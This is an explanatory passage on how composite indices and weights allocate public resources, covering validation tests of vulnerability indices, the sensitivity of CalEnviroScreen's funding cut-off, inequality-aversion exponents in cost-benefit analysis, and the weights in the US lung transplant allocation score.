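The CDC index did worst, with every significant result in the wrong direction. Rufat and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the index's housing and transportation theme, which rated Manhattan as vulnerable because many residents rent and have no car, even though the area is expensive.

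The expert-weighted index and the CDC index were the most closely correlated pair, yet one was positively associated with affected renters and the other negatively. This is a particular problem for anyone who relies on agreement between indices. Rufat and colleagues ran more than 100 statistical tests, so some significant results could have arisen by chance. Of the results in the table, only these two would remain significant under the strict correction they discuss.

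The indices explained little in ordinary regressions. An index and water depth together accounted for 6 per cent or less of the variation in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other case, the CDC index was negatively linked with affected renters, and the regression accounted for 14 per cent of the variation. The spatial models fitted far better, but they also use information from neighbouring tracts, so their fit can't be credited to the indices.

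Rufat and colleagues recommend the profile approach because outcomes differed between the five groups in the expected direction. Much of this difference came from one group, which combined many older people and nursing home residents with vacant housing and mobile homes, and had worse results on all four outcomes. In the spatial models, the group with high vulnerability on nearly every other measure was significantly linked only to property loss. The comparison somewhat favours the profiles, because five categories can fit patterns that a single rising score can't. Profiles would also be less convenient for an agency that needs a ranked list.

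### Other tests against outcomes

Rufat and colleagues searched 116 articles from 2008 to 2017 and found only 11 validation studies. About half of the analyses did not account for the severity of the hazard, and only one study accounted for similarities between neighbouring places. Either omission can make an index look more predictive than it is.

The earlier results don't show that one index is best. According to the review, Bakkensen and colleagues (2017) compared indices across American counties for severe weather, controlling for the size and frequency of events. The CDC index and SoVI were both significantly linked to property loss. SoVI was also significantly linked to disaster declarations, but neither index was significantly linked to deaths. In the Sandy study, however, SoVI had no clear link to property loss and the CDC index had a negative one. The two studies used different map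 units, hazards and definitions of loss, so their results could both be right.

The COVID-19 vaccination data in Virginia show how hard it is to test an index fairly. In the six counties that at least three indices had listed, between 46.7 and 65.7 per cent of adults were fully vaccinated by January 2023. Craig and Tazewell counties, which none of the four indices had listed, were at 46.7 and 51.8 per cent. Sa and Frydenlund selected their low-vaccination examples from places that the indices had mostly left out, so the examples show that the indices missed some places but can't be used to estimate how often. Outreach may also have raised vaccination in the listed counties, and an index looks less accurate after an agency has acted on it successfully.

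Bouka and Moulaye Ismail tested the shipping index on three shocks. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, trade relative to GDP fell by 7.3 per cent in the least vulnerable quarter of economies and 12.3 per cent in the most vulnerable quarter. The rank correlation between vulnerability and the change in trade was −0.25. In the financial crisis of 2008–2009 it was +0.23, so economies with higher vulnerability scores tended to lose less. For the attacks on Red Sea shipping from late 2023, it was −0.09 and not statistically significant.

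They interpret the opposite signs as evidence that the index specifically captures vulnerability to supply interruptions, since the financial crisis was a collapse in demand. That is possible, but the Red Sea attacks also interrupted supply. For that shock, they argue that the index omits dependence on particular routes. With a separate explanation for each shock, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the index. The pandemic result may also have another cause, because many small island states have both weak shipping links and a large tourist trade, which collapsed in 2020 for reasons unrelated to ports.

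### Vulnerability and realised loss

Defenders of vulnerability indices can object that these tests use the wrong standard, because vulnerability is a predisposition to harm, and a highly vulnerable town that no storm reaches will record no losses. Controlling for water depth answers only part of this objection, because the records also depend on what people own and whether they ask for help.

Dollar losses are a particularly poor measure of how badly a disaster affects a household. If a flood destroys 10 per cent of the value of a $400,000 house and 40 per cent of the value of an $80,000 mobile home, the losses are $40,000 and $32,000. The better-off household has lost more money, but the other has lost a much larger share of its home. Rufat and colleagues reduced this bias by dividing losses by home values. Applications for aid are also a flawed measure, because a well-insured household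 may not need to apply and a poor household may not know that it can.

Rufat and colleagues similarly note that their own negative results could mean that the index is a poor proxy, that the outcome fails to capture social harm, or that the assumed link between them is wrong. The CDC index's failure on Sandy is therefore evidence against using it to predict those four outcomes in that region, and weaker evidence against using it for other disasters.

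If the reply is used to explain away every possible result, no outcome can count as evidence for the index, and its users have to trust the designers' choice of indicators. Rufat and colleagues suggest that researchers should first be able to complete the sentence "If you are more vulnerable, then…" with a specific disaster outcome, which turns the general concept into a testable prediction.

The outcome an index should predict depends on what the agency intends to do. An agency that plans evacuations could test whether people in high-scoring places were slower to leave in past storms. One that funds rebuilding should look at how long residents took to return. The review by Rufat and colleagues cites Finch, Emrich and Cutter (2010), who found lower rates of return in more vulnerable areas of New Orleans after accounting for flood depth. An index could predict return rates well and immediate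 damage badly, which would make it useful for allocating rebuilding grants but a poor guide to where to send rescue boats.

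## Cut-offs that turn scores into funding

Since 2014, California has used a cut-off on CalEnviroScreen, its composite score of pollution and vulnerability, to decide which census tracts get priority for climate funding. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) builds the score, and its parent body, the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), uses it to designate "disadvantaged communities". The state reserves part of the money that large polluters pay for greenhouse gas permits for these communities.

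### The formula and the line

Version 4.0, which OEHHA released in 2021, has 21 indicators in four groups. OEHHA converts each indicator to a percentile rank and averages the ranks within each group. It then averages the groups into two halves, giving environmental effects half the weight of exposures, and multiplies the halves:

CalEnviroScreen score = pollution burden × population characteristics

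| Half | Group | Indicators | Stated weight of each indicator within its half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution burden | Exposures | Ozone, fine particles, diesel soot, drinking water, lead, pesticides, toxic releases, traffic | 1/12 |
| Pollution burden | Environmental effects | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, solid waste | 1/15 |
| Population characteristics | Sensitive populations | Asthma, cardiovascular disease, low birth weight | 1/6 |
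| Population characteristics | Socioeconomic factors | Education, housing burden, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 1/10 |

Each half runs from 0 to 10, so the score runs from 0 to 100. Source Cooperative, a data-hosting service, gives this range for the current version. Low birth weight counts for a sixth of its half mainly because its group has only three indicators.

CalEPA designates the tracts in the top 25 per cent of scores. The 2012 law behind the programme, Senate Bill 535, doesn't specify how many communities should qualify. CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) supports the 25 per cent cut-off with statistics such as the shares of adults without a high school diploma (15.3 per cent), households with severe housing costs (21 per cent) and Californians who are poor or nearly poor (34.8 per cent). Those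 statistics would support almost any cut-off between 15 and 35 per cent. CalEPA's better argument for a fairly high cut-off is that a wide designation would spread the money too thinly to help anyone much.

Since 2016, state law has reserved at least 25 per cent of the permit money for designated communities. At least another 10 per cent must go to low-income communities and households, with half of that going to those within half a mile of a designated tract. CalMatters (2026) reports that designated communities have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015. Other funders use the score too. One Bay Area grant programme, which helped pay for 300 air purifiers in San Francisco, gave preference to tracts in the top 30 per cent.

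In version 4.0, two tracts with nearly equal scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The first scores 9.2 on pollution burden and 4.3 on population characteristics, for a product of 39.56, and doesn't qualify. The second scores 6.5 and 6.1, for a product of 39.65, and qualifies. If OEHHA averaged the two component scores instead of multiplying them, the first tract would score higher, at 6.75 to the second's 6.3.

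### Eight versions of the same score

That pair of tracts comes from an audit by Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*. California publishes both the formula and the data, so they could rebuild version 4.0 and check that they matched every official designation. They then varied three choices, with two options for each:

- **Rescaling:** percentile ranks or z-scores.
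- **Combination:** multiplying the two halves or averaging them.
- **Health data:** the three official indicators, or those plus survey-based estimates for asthma, heart disease, chronic lung disease, kidney disease and cancer.

The table gives the share of all 8,035 tracts that gain or lose designation under each specification.

| Rescaling | Combination | Health data | Tracts that change designation |
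|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | Multiply | Official | Reference |
| Percentile rank | Average | Official | 1.4% |
| Percentile rank | Multiply | Extended | 4.3% |
| Percentile rank | Average | Extended | 4.8% |
| Z-score | Multiply | Official | 5.4% |
| Z-score | Multiply | Extended | 7.9% |
| Z-score | Average | Official | 8.4% |
| Z-score | Average | Extended | 9.8% |

Switching to z-scores has the largest effect of any single change (5.3 per cent in the paper's main text, 5.4 in its supplement). Averaging has hardly any effect with percentile ranks but adds three percentage points with z-scores.

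Turnover among designated tracts is higher than these percentages, which are shares of all tracts. Because the designated share is fixed at a quarter, as many tracts lose the designation as gain it. A change in status for 9.8 per cent of all tracts therefore means about a fifth of the designated ones lose theirs.

Nearly 1,300 tracts, or 16.1 per cent, change designation under at least one of the seven alternatives. That figure depends partly on the number of alternatives, since a tract counts if it changes under any of them. Replacing tract data with block-group data for the socioeconomic indicators, for example, raises it to 16.5 per cent. Huynh and colleagues think 16.1 per cent is probably too low, because they tried only a few of the plausible specifications. But the extended health data change what the score measures as well as how, so someone who thinks cancer doesn't belong in the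 score could discount those four rows.

The audit also recorded the gap between each tract's highest and lowest percentile rank across the eight specifications. A regression on those gaps predicted that a tract at the cut-off could move by as much as 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. These figures are the widths of intervals meant to cover 95 per cent of cases, so a typical tract moves less. The difference matters for funding because California sets its cut-off where ranks are much less certain than near the top.

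Percentile ranks explain some of this. Across the indicators, the median distance is 0.6 standard deviations between the 60th and 80th percentiles and 2.6 between the 80th and 99th. CalEnviroScreen treats these two gaps as nearly equal. With z-scores, a tract with one or two extreme problems can overtake many tracts that are moderately bad on everything.

The audit also tested the score by leaving out whole groups of indicators, because the permit money pays for things as different as affordable housing, farm subsidies and public transport. Pollution may be of little use in deciding where to build affordable housing, but the same list of designated tracts is used for that decision too. Dropping the exposure indicators changed the designation of 16.9 per cent of tracts, and dropping any other group changed 7.4 to 8.1 per cent.

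As with the indices in earlier sections, the stated weights are a poor guide to each indicator's influence. In a random pair of one designated and one undesignated tract, the designated tract has the worse education figure about 91 per cent of the time. It has the worse pesticide figure only 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Education correlates with many other indicators in the score, while pesticide use doesn't. This difference matters a good deal because people use the tool to find pollution.

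### What a designation is worth

Designated tracts receive more money than others, but they are also poorer and more polluted, so they might have received more anyway. To isolate the effect of designation, Huynh and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just above a cut-off with places just below it. A tract at the 75.1st percentile should resemble one at the 74.9th in nearly every way except its designation, so designation probably causes any sudden jump in funding at the cut-off.

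They took the state's climate spending for 2017 to 2021 and the scores from version 3.0, which guided it. The model was:

log(funding) = constant + jump × designated + trend in percentile rank + other tract characteristics

"Designated" equals 1 for tracts above the cut-off and 0 for tracts below it. The trend allows for funding that rises gradually with the score. The other characteristics include race, poverty and the two halves of the score. The main estimate used only tracts within about four percentile points of the cut-off.

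Designation increased a tract's funding by an estimated 104 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 62 to 145. The increase came to $2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 designated tracts, or about $1 million each. *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the audit, gives the same estimates. The increase ranged from 79 to 168 per cent in the preprint's checks, which used other bandwidths, other subsets of projects and methods that match similar tracts.

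The doubling is better supported than the dollar total, because a discontinuity design measures the effect only at the cut-off. Multiplying that effect across all 2,007 tracts assumes that designation has the same effect on a tract at the 99th percentile as on one at the 76th. The records also list some projects only by legislative district. Huynh and colleagues assigned the reserved part of that money to the eligible tracts in the district, which is reasonable but creates some of the measured funding gap by assumption. They also lacked detailed figures on private grants that follow the same list, which could make their estimate too low.

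By this estimate, a tract that rises from the 74.9th percentile to the 75.1st can expect about twice the funding. Because the designation is all or nothing, a tract that rises from the 76th to the 99th gains nothing further from it, although its score has changed far more. A tract just below the cut-off can still compete for other funds, including those for low-income areas.

A cut-off has one advantage when scores are noisy. If the state paid every tract in proportion to its score, each error would change a tract's grant a little. With a cut-off, an error changes funding only if it moves a tract across the line, and 84 per cent of tracts stayed on the same side under all eight specifications. The errors therefore affect only the remaining tracts, for which a minor revision can be worth a million dollars.

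### Who gains from each version

Different specifications favour different groups. Huynh and colleagues compared the official score with the alternative in the last row of the table, which uses z-scores, averaging and the extended health data. The alternative designated tracts with more people of colour living in poverty but fewer people of colour overall, so someone who cares about racial equity could defend either result.

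The choice of health indicators involves a similar conflict. Kidney disease and cancer are both linked to pollution, which is a good reason to include them. But adding them would reduce the share of the score given to low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants. With five equally weighted conditions instead of three, its weight within its half of the score would fall from a sixth to a tenth. The audit found that tracts with large Black populations would lose designation as a result. Including cancer would not prevent this because, although cancer also affects Black residents disproportionately, the disparity is smaller.

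Version 4.0 measures respiratory health by emergency room visits for asthma. Immigrants tend to use emergency rooms less, and many come from countries where asthma is rarer, though they may have other lung problems. When Huynh and colleagues used survey estimates of chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with at least 30 per cent foreign-born residents qualified.

A designer can favour a group on purpose as well as by accident. To measure how much, the audit searched for the specification that would designate the most tracts represented by one political party in the state assembly. The search could use either rescaling method, either combination rule and any weights between 0.1 and 0.9. It adjusted the weights step by step and kept the changes that helped. For the party with fewer designated tracts, the best specification raised the number by 39 per cent and the worst cut it by 34 per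 cent.

Huynh and colleagues don't allege that anyone in California has done this. The figures are also upper limits, because the search could give one indicator nine times the weight of another, and OEHHA would have to explain such weights in public. A smaller bias would be harder to catch. An official who preferred z-scores because of who would benefit could give the same technical reasons as one who sincerely thought z-scores suited the data better.

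### Combining several models

As a remedy, Huynh and colleagues propose designating a tract if any one of several reasonable models puts it in the top quarter. CalEPA had already done something similar in 2022, when it moved to version 4.0 and let 307 tracts keep their version 3.0 status.

By the audit's measure, combining those two versions reduced the score's sensitivity by 40.7 per cent. Adding the alternative model as a third brought the reduction to 71.0 per cent. The paper's figure of 51.1 per cent is the reduction from two models to three, as sensitivity falls from 59.3 per cent of its original level to 29.0 per cent. The third model increases the number of designated tracts by about 10 per cent, so if total funding stays the same, the average designated tract gets about 9 per cent less.

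Part of this improvement follows from how the sensitivity is defined. The alternative model is one of the eight specifications used to define it, so including that model guarantees that the tracts it favours can no longer lose out. The remedy also corrects only one kind of error, adding tracts that one model wrongly excludes but keeping those that a model wrongly includes. Wrongly including a tract is probably the better mistake when missing a polluted neighbourhood does great harm and adding an extra one only slightly reduces the share for the rest. The approach becomes harder to defend as the list grows, and tiers or weighted lotteries, which the paper also mentions, would avoid the problem.

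### Version 5.0

OEHHA published a draft of version 5.0 in January 2026 and the final version on 1 July. The new version keeps the basic formula but adds two indicators, diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution such as petrol stations and oil wells, which bring the total to 23. It also uses the 2020 census boundaries, which add more than 1,000 tracts.

According to CalEPA, about 80 per cent of the tracts in the top quarter stayed there. The new data, boundaries and indicators therefore replaced about as many designated tracts as the most different specification in the audit did, although the boundary changes make this comparison rough. Adding diabetes also reduces low birth weight's share of its half from a sixth to an eighth, if the four health indicators count equally. Whether Black neighbourhoods lose from this change depends on how unequally diabetes is distributed.

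The dispute over the new version has centred on San Francisco. CalMatters reported that six tracts in Chinatown and the Tenderloin, two dense and mostly poor neighbourhoods, were in the top quarter in the draft but not in the final version. Between the two versions, OEHHA corrected statewide data on diesel soot, fine particles, hazardous waste and cleanup sites, partly because Bay Area residents had complained about low scores. Amy Gilson, an OEHHA spokesperson, said the corrections produced "very minor changes" in the indicator scores of some Bay Area tracts and only slightly affected the region's share of the top quarter.

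This may well be true, but it doesn't help the six tracts. Version 5.0 scores 9,033 tracts, so each percentile point contains about 90 of them, and a tract near the cut-off can lose its place by falling only slightly. Corrections to other tracts' data can be enough to push it below the cut-off.

OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* reports that 183 tracts moved by more than 30 percentile points between versions 4.0 and 5.0, and that only 38 of them had been above the 75th percentile. OEHHA attributes the fall in most of those 38 to new tract boundaries. The small number is reassuring about large swings, but a tract near the cut-off can lose its designation after a much smaller drop. OEHHA's map now marks tracts with sharp changes, and the agency advises users to look at local information as well.

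One of the steepest falls was in Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighbourhood around a contaminated former naval shipyard. OEHHA investigated and found that the draft had left out some diesel emissions, and that a wrong address had removed a large producer of hazardous waste from the tract. It corrected both errors. But the tract's population had also doubled within the same boundary, probably because better-off people had moved into new housing. Their arrival lowers the tract's average vulnerability without improving anything for the people who already lived beside the shipyard. More accurate data can't fix this, because a tract average combines old and new residents.

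### The agency's defence

OEHHA's main reply is that the score ranks places across California and doesn't measure absolute need, so a neighbourhood can have serious pollution and still rank low. A statewide ranking also requires data that exist for the whole state. The score leaves out indoor air quality, for instance, because San Francisco has figures on it but most of California doesn't. State scientists defended their methods in a published report, saying the methods "prioritize generalizability, dissemination, and utilization without sacrificing accuracy", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The first three claims are fair, but accuracy is harder to establish because nobody has a true list of disadvantaged tracts to compare with the score.

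OEHHA answered that new weights or other structural changes to the formula were "not feasible for version 5.0" and would need longer research and consultation. It plans to begin that work in 2027, along with a review of climate data for version 6.0. This caution is reasonable because billions of dollars depend on the formula, and a hurried change would also cause some communities to lose funding arbitrarily.

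OEHHA does not have to wait to publish a sensitivity analysis. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) recommends that developers check the statistical robustness of every step, and CalEPA's *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026) presents the new version as following that advice. Huynh and colleagues ran their tests on public data without changing anyone's designation. OEHHA could do the same for version 5.0 and list the tracts whose designation depends on the specification.

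Huynh now goes further than the audit, telling CalMatters that composite scores are exploratory tools and that people shouldn't base decisions on them at all. But the law requires CalEPA to identify disadvantaged communities by geographic, socioeconomic, health and environmental criteria, so the agency would have to weigh them somehow even without a score.

### The 2026 designation

CalEPA proposed its new list on the day OEHHA released version 5.0. The final version followed in September, and OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* gives the numbers:

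| Route to designation | Tracts |
|---|---|
| Top 25 per cent of overall scores in version 5.0 | 2,259 |
| No overall score, but in the top 5 per cent for pollution | 9 |
| Carried over from version 4.0 | 436 |
| Lands under the control of federally recognised tribes | not counted in tracts |

The first three routes cover 2,704 of the state's 9,106 tracts, or 29.7 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent in 2022. The second route exists because ports, airports and industrial zones can be heavily polluted but have too few residents for a population score. CalEPA includes tribal lands as a whole because tribes are sovereign and are not required to report much of the data behind the score.

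The carry-over rule in effect combines two models, as the audit recommended, but both use the same formula, so the rule protects tracts more directly from new data and boundaries than from the choice between percentile ranks and z-scores. The protection lasts for only one update. The rule covers tracts that qualified on their version 4.0 scores. A tract that last qualified under version 3.0 kept its status in 2022 but has now lost it, unless its new score is high enough or it overlaps a tract that the rule covers. Inside Climate News' *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods* describes a resident with mould and mice in her home whose tract was about to lose its designation, although she said conditions in the neighbourhood hadn't improved.

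Brightline Defense (2026), a San Francisco environmental justice group, argued in its comments that the designation had failed the city's poor neighbourhoods for more than ten years. It asked CalEPA to add tracts that had qualified under version 3.0, widen the threshold to the top 35 per cent and include tracts within half a mile of a high-scoring one. The Bay Area Legislative Caucus (2026) also asked for changes to the criteria. CalEPA adopted the four categories it had proposed in July, with the same tract counts.

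Any of these changes would have helped some tracts and hurt others on the list. Pruitt (2026), writing for the California Environmental Justice Alliance, objected that CalEPA had not shown the public how most of the options would change the map, and asked for the analysis behind each one. CalEPA did publish such a test for one small choice, which was how much a new tract must overlap an old one to inherit its designation. It found that thresholds from 15 to 50 per cent gave results that differed by only two tracts, and it chose 25 per cent.

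## Deriving equity weights from ethical principles

California's cut-off gives every designated tract the same priority, however badly off it is. An equity weight can rise gradually with need, but someone has to decide how steeply. In the four-district example, a household in C counted as much as 1.75 households in A. That ratio came from min-max rescaling, not from any view about what the two households deserve. Welfare economists can derive such a ratio from a stated principle, using people's incomes instead of an index.

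### From the value of a pound to a weight

The principle is that an extra pound usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call that good the marginal utility of income, and they often assume that it falls as income y rises:

marginal utility = 1 / y^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how fast marginal utility falls as income rises. A 1 per cent rise in income lowers marginal utility by about η per cent. If η is zero, an extra pound does the same good for everyone.

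Turning this into a weight takes two more assumptions. People with the same income must gain equally from an extra pound, and the aim of policy must be the largest total of well-being, with nobody's well-being counting for more than anyone else's. A pound should then count in proportion to the good it does. If a household with the median income has a weight of 1, the formula is:

weight = (1 / own income^η) / (1 / median income^η) = (median income / own income)^η

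| Household income | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 4 | 6.96 | 16 |
| Half the median | 2 | 2.64 | 4 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Four times the median | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

One way to judge these values is to imagine a transfer in which some of the money is lost. Suppose the government takes £1 from a household with four times the median income and gives what remains to one with half the median. Leaving aside any effect on work and saving, an η of 1 implies that the transfer is worthwhile if more than 12.5p arrives. With an η of 2, anything above 1.6p is enough. Someone who finds the 1.6p threshold absurdly low has a reason to prefer a lower η.

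With an η of 1.3, the formula would justify the ratio of 1.75 only if a typical household in C had an income about 35 per cent below that of a typical household in A. But A has twice C's poverty rate, so typical households in A are probably poorer.

### Official use in the United States and Britain

In November 2023, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The revision included the formula above in a footnote, with an η of 1.4. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that supports such weights, notes that the revision encouraged agencies to use a weighted analysis but didn't require it.

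*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2023) reports that the revision would apply to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. An executive order (White House, 2025) then required OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025). The revision was therefore fully in force for less than two months, too short a time to show how the weights would have changed regulation.

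Britain still uses the formula to appraise public spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) sets η at 1.3, so a household with half the median income has a weight of 2.46. Analysts must first adjust incomes for household size, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They must also show weighted results beside unweighted ones. The housing ministry, MHCLG, advises that the weights matter most for policies that help people on low incomes relatively more than others.

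The Treasury uses a different η when it compares people across time. Future generations will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good, which is one reason to discount future benefits. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an η of 1.0 here. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people will be 1.8 times as rich in 30 years, and this part of the discount reduces the value of their pound to 55p. Yet a household that is 1.8 times as rich as the median today has a weight of only 0.46. There may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it can't be derived from the formula alone.

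### What the exponent does to a result

The same guidance cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for η, as well as the value of 1.0 that the Treasury assumed in 2003. Estimates differ partly because researchers infer η from different evidence, such as life-satisfaction surveys, the risks people accept or how steeply governments tax high incomes. A person's caution with their own money need not match what they think society owes the poor, so better data may never make these estimates converge.

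The differences can change a decision. Suppose median-income taxpayers pay £10 million for a flood barrier that prevents £4.5 million of losses for households with half the median income.

| η | Weighted benefit (£ million) | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 1.3 | 11.1 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | 12.7 | 1.27 |

Weighted benefits exceed the cost with the η that the Treasury uses for welfare weights, but not with the one it uses for discounting. The result changes at an η of 1.15. The Green Book calls this a switching value and asks analysts to calculate switching values for their preferred option. Officials can then see that the case for the barrier depends on whether they think η is above or below 1.15, which is more useful than a single weighted total.

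The choice of η matters much less for people near the median than for people far below it. As η goes from 1 to 1.5, the weight for a household at 90 per cent of the median income rises only from 1.11 to 1.17, while the weight for a household at a quarter of the median doubles from 4 to 8.

### From total benefit to the worst-off person

Designers of algorithms often use a related family of formulas, the generalised or power means. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study them as objectives for systems that affect several groups at once, such as a health programme that can contact only some of its participants. If N people receive benefits x₁, x₂ and so on, all above zero, the mean with parameter p is:

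p-mean = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … ) / N]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, so the best plan is the one with the largest total benefit. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest benefit anyone receives, so in the limit only the worst-off person counts.

Engineers allocate network capacity using α-fairness, which maximises the sum of x^(1 − α) / (1 − α) over everyone, or the sum of the logarithms when α is 1. The plan that maximises this sum also maximises the p-mean with p = 1 − α. An extra unit for someone who has x adds 1 / x^α to the sum, which is the formula for marginal utility with α in place of η.

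The table applies the means to three plans for two people.

| p | α | Plan 1: benefits of 10 and 2 | Plan 2: benefits of 7 and 4 | Plan 3: benefits of 5 and 5 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.47 | 5.29 | 5.00 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 3.33 | 5.09 | 5.00 | 2 |
| −∞ | ∞ | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3 |

Plan 1 is best when p is above 0.62, Plan 3 when it is below −1.49, and Plan 2 in between. Lowering p from 0.63 to 0.61 therefore switches the best plan from Plan 1 to Plan 2, which takes 3 units from the first person and gives 2 to the second, but Plan 2 remains best when p falls from 0.6 to −1.4. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can lead to dramatically different policies, and they propose giving decision-makers a small set of policies that covers the whole range of p.

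α and η play the same mathematical role but can mean different things. Economists present η as a fact about how much good money does. A designer who chooses α may be making a moral judgement, for example that the worse off should have priority even when an extra unit benefits them no more than it would anyone else.

After fixing the parameter, the designer must still decide whether x stands for what people gain or how well off they end up. If it stands for gains, a millionaire who gains little counts as the worst-off person. The designer must also decide whether to average over chance outcomes before or after applying the mean. Suppose a programme can give two people 4 each or toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. The coin toss gives each person an expected benefit of 5, so with p = 0 it scores 5 if the designer averages first. If the designer applies the mean to each outcome first,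 the coin toss scores 3, which is less than the 4 scored by the certain option. Kim and colleagues cover both methods and suggest that averaging first suits policies that run many times.

A principle of this kind makes the disputed choice easier to find. An opponent of the flood barrier can change one exponent and recalculate the result, which is far simpler than arguing over the indicators, rescaling and weights of an index. But the principle does not determine which exponent the two sides should use.

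### How the United States ranks people for lungs

Some allocation problems involve several principles that have no common unit. In 2024, American hospitals added 3,710 people to the waiting list for lungs and transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. Since March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) has ranked candidates by a composite score whose weights came from consultation, simulation and argument.

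Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, set out the design. The old system sorted candidates into 36 classes, partly by whether they were within 250 nautical miles of the donor. A very ill patient 251 miles away could rank below a healthier one at 249. The new score multiplies each candidate's rating on nine attributes, from 0 to 100, by these weights and adds up the results:

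| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25% |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25% |
| Under 18 | 20% |
| Blood type that makes matching harder | 5% |
| Immune system likely to reject many donors' organs | 5% |
| Height that makes matching harder | 5% |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5% |
| Lower travel costs | 5% |
| Other advantages of being near the donor | 5% |

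The weights make the trade-offs explicit. Being under 18 is worth 20 points, the same as an 80-point difference in urgency rating, so a child rated 10 for urgency ties with an adult rated 90 if they are otherwise equal. Here too, an attribute's stated weight differs from its actual influence. Few lung candidates are children or former donors, so those two attributes probably explain little of the variation in scores, though they can decide the outcome for those candidates.

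The rating scales also contain ethical judgements. The scale for survival after a transplant is a straight line because the committee wanted each extra day of life to count the same. The committee curved the urgency scale to give more points per day to people with the least time, because someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chances when one day passes, while someone who can wait 100 days loses only 1 per cent.

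OPTN first looked for the weights that would best reproduce the old rules for adult donors. These were 81 per cent for proximity and 10 per cent for medical priority, which seem hard to defend in public. Next, 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compared the attributes in pairs. Most gave little weight to efficiency, but people from the organisations that collect organs gave it more. Because the respondents volunteered, another group might have produced different weights.

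The committee departed from some of the respondents' answers. Respondents wanted a weight of about 12 per cent for former donors, but the committee gave them 5 per cent because they very rarely need lungs and a higher weight would have taken points from other attributes. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also tested weights by computer and found that a child's chance of a transplant hardly improved once the weight on being under 18 passed 20 per cent.

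A national transplant registry then simulated six versions. The table compares the old rules with two of those versions, both of which give efficiency a weight of 10 per cent.

| Simulated outcome | Old rules | Urgency and survival 25% each | Urgency 33.3%, survival 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 231 |
| Recipients who die within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.7% |
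| Median distance to donor, nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 345 |

Putting more weight on urgency would have prevented more deaths on the waiting list, but the committee chose equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant, and because most respondents considered the two equally important. The committee could use simulation to predict the effects of each option, but it still had to decide which deaths and years of life to count.

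### What happened after the change

Early results are encouraging. *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, compares the first year with the period before. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17, a drop of 29 per cent. The fall in deaths agrees with the simulations, but they had predicted a lower transplant rate. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the new score's effect from other changes, such as a larger supply of usable lungs, so the score may account for only part of the improvement.

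The weighting for blood type worked less well. People with type O can receive only type O lungs, while type O lungs can go to almost anyone. The modelling had suggested that a weight of about 5 per cent would even out access, and that more than 10 per cent might overcompensate. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* notes that OPTN changed the blood type scale in September 2023, six months after the launch. OPTN (2025) reports that about 14.5 per cent of type O lungs still went to people with other blood types after the change. Committee members also noted that candidates in diagnosis group B, which covers diseases of the lungs' blood vessels, were more likely to die or become too ill for a transplant, even when reviewers had approved an exception to their score.

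The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that access seems to have improved for short candidates, women and some people with sensitised immune systems, but that gaps remain for candidates with blood type O, highly sensitised patients and those at hospitals that accept fewer of the lungs they are offered. No weight in the score can correct the last gap, because it depends on whether hospitals accept the lungs offered to them after candidates are ranked.

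### The debate over explicit weights

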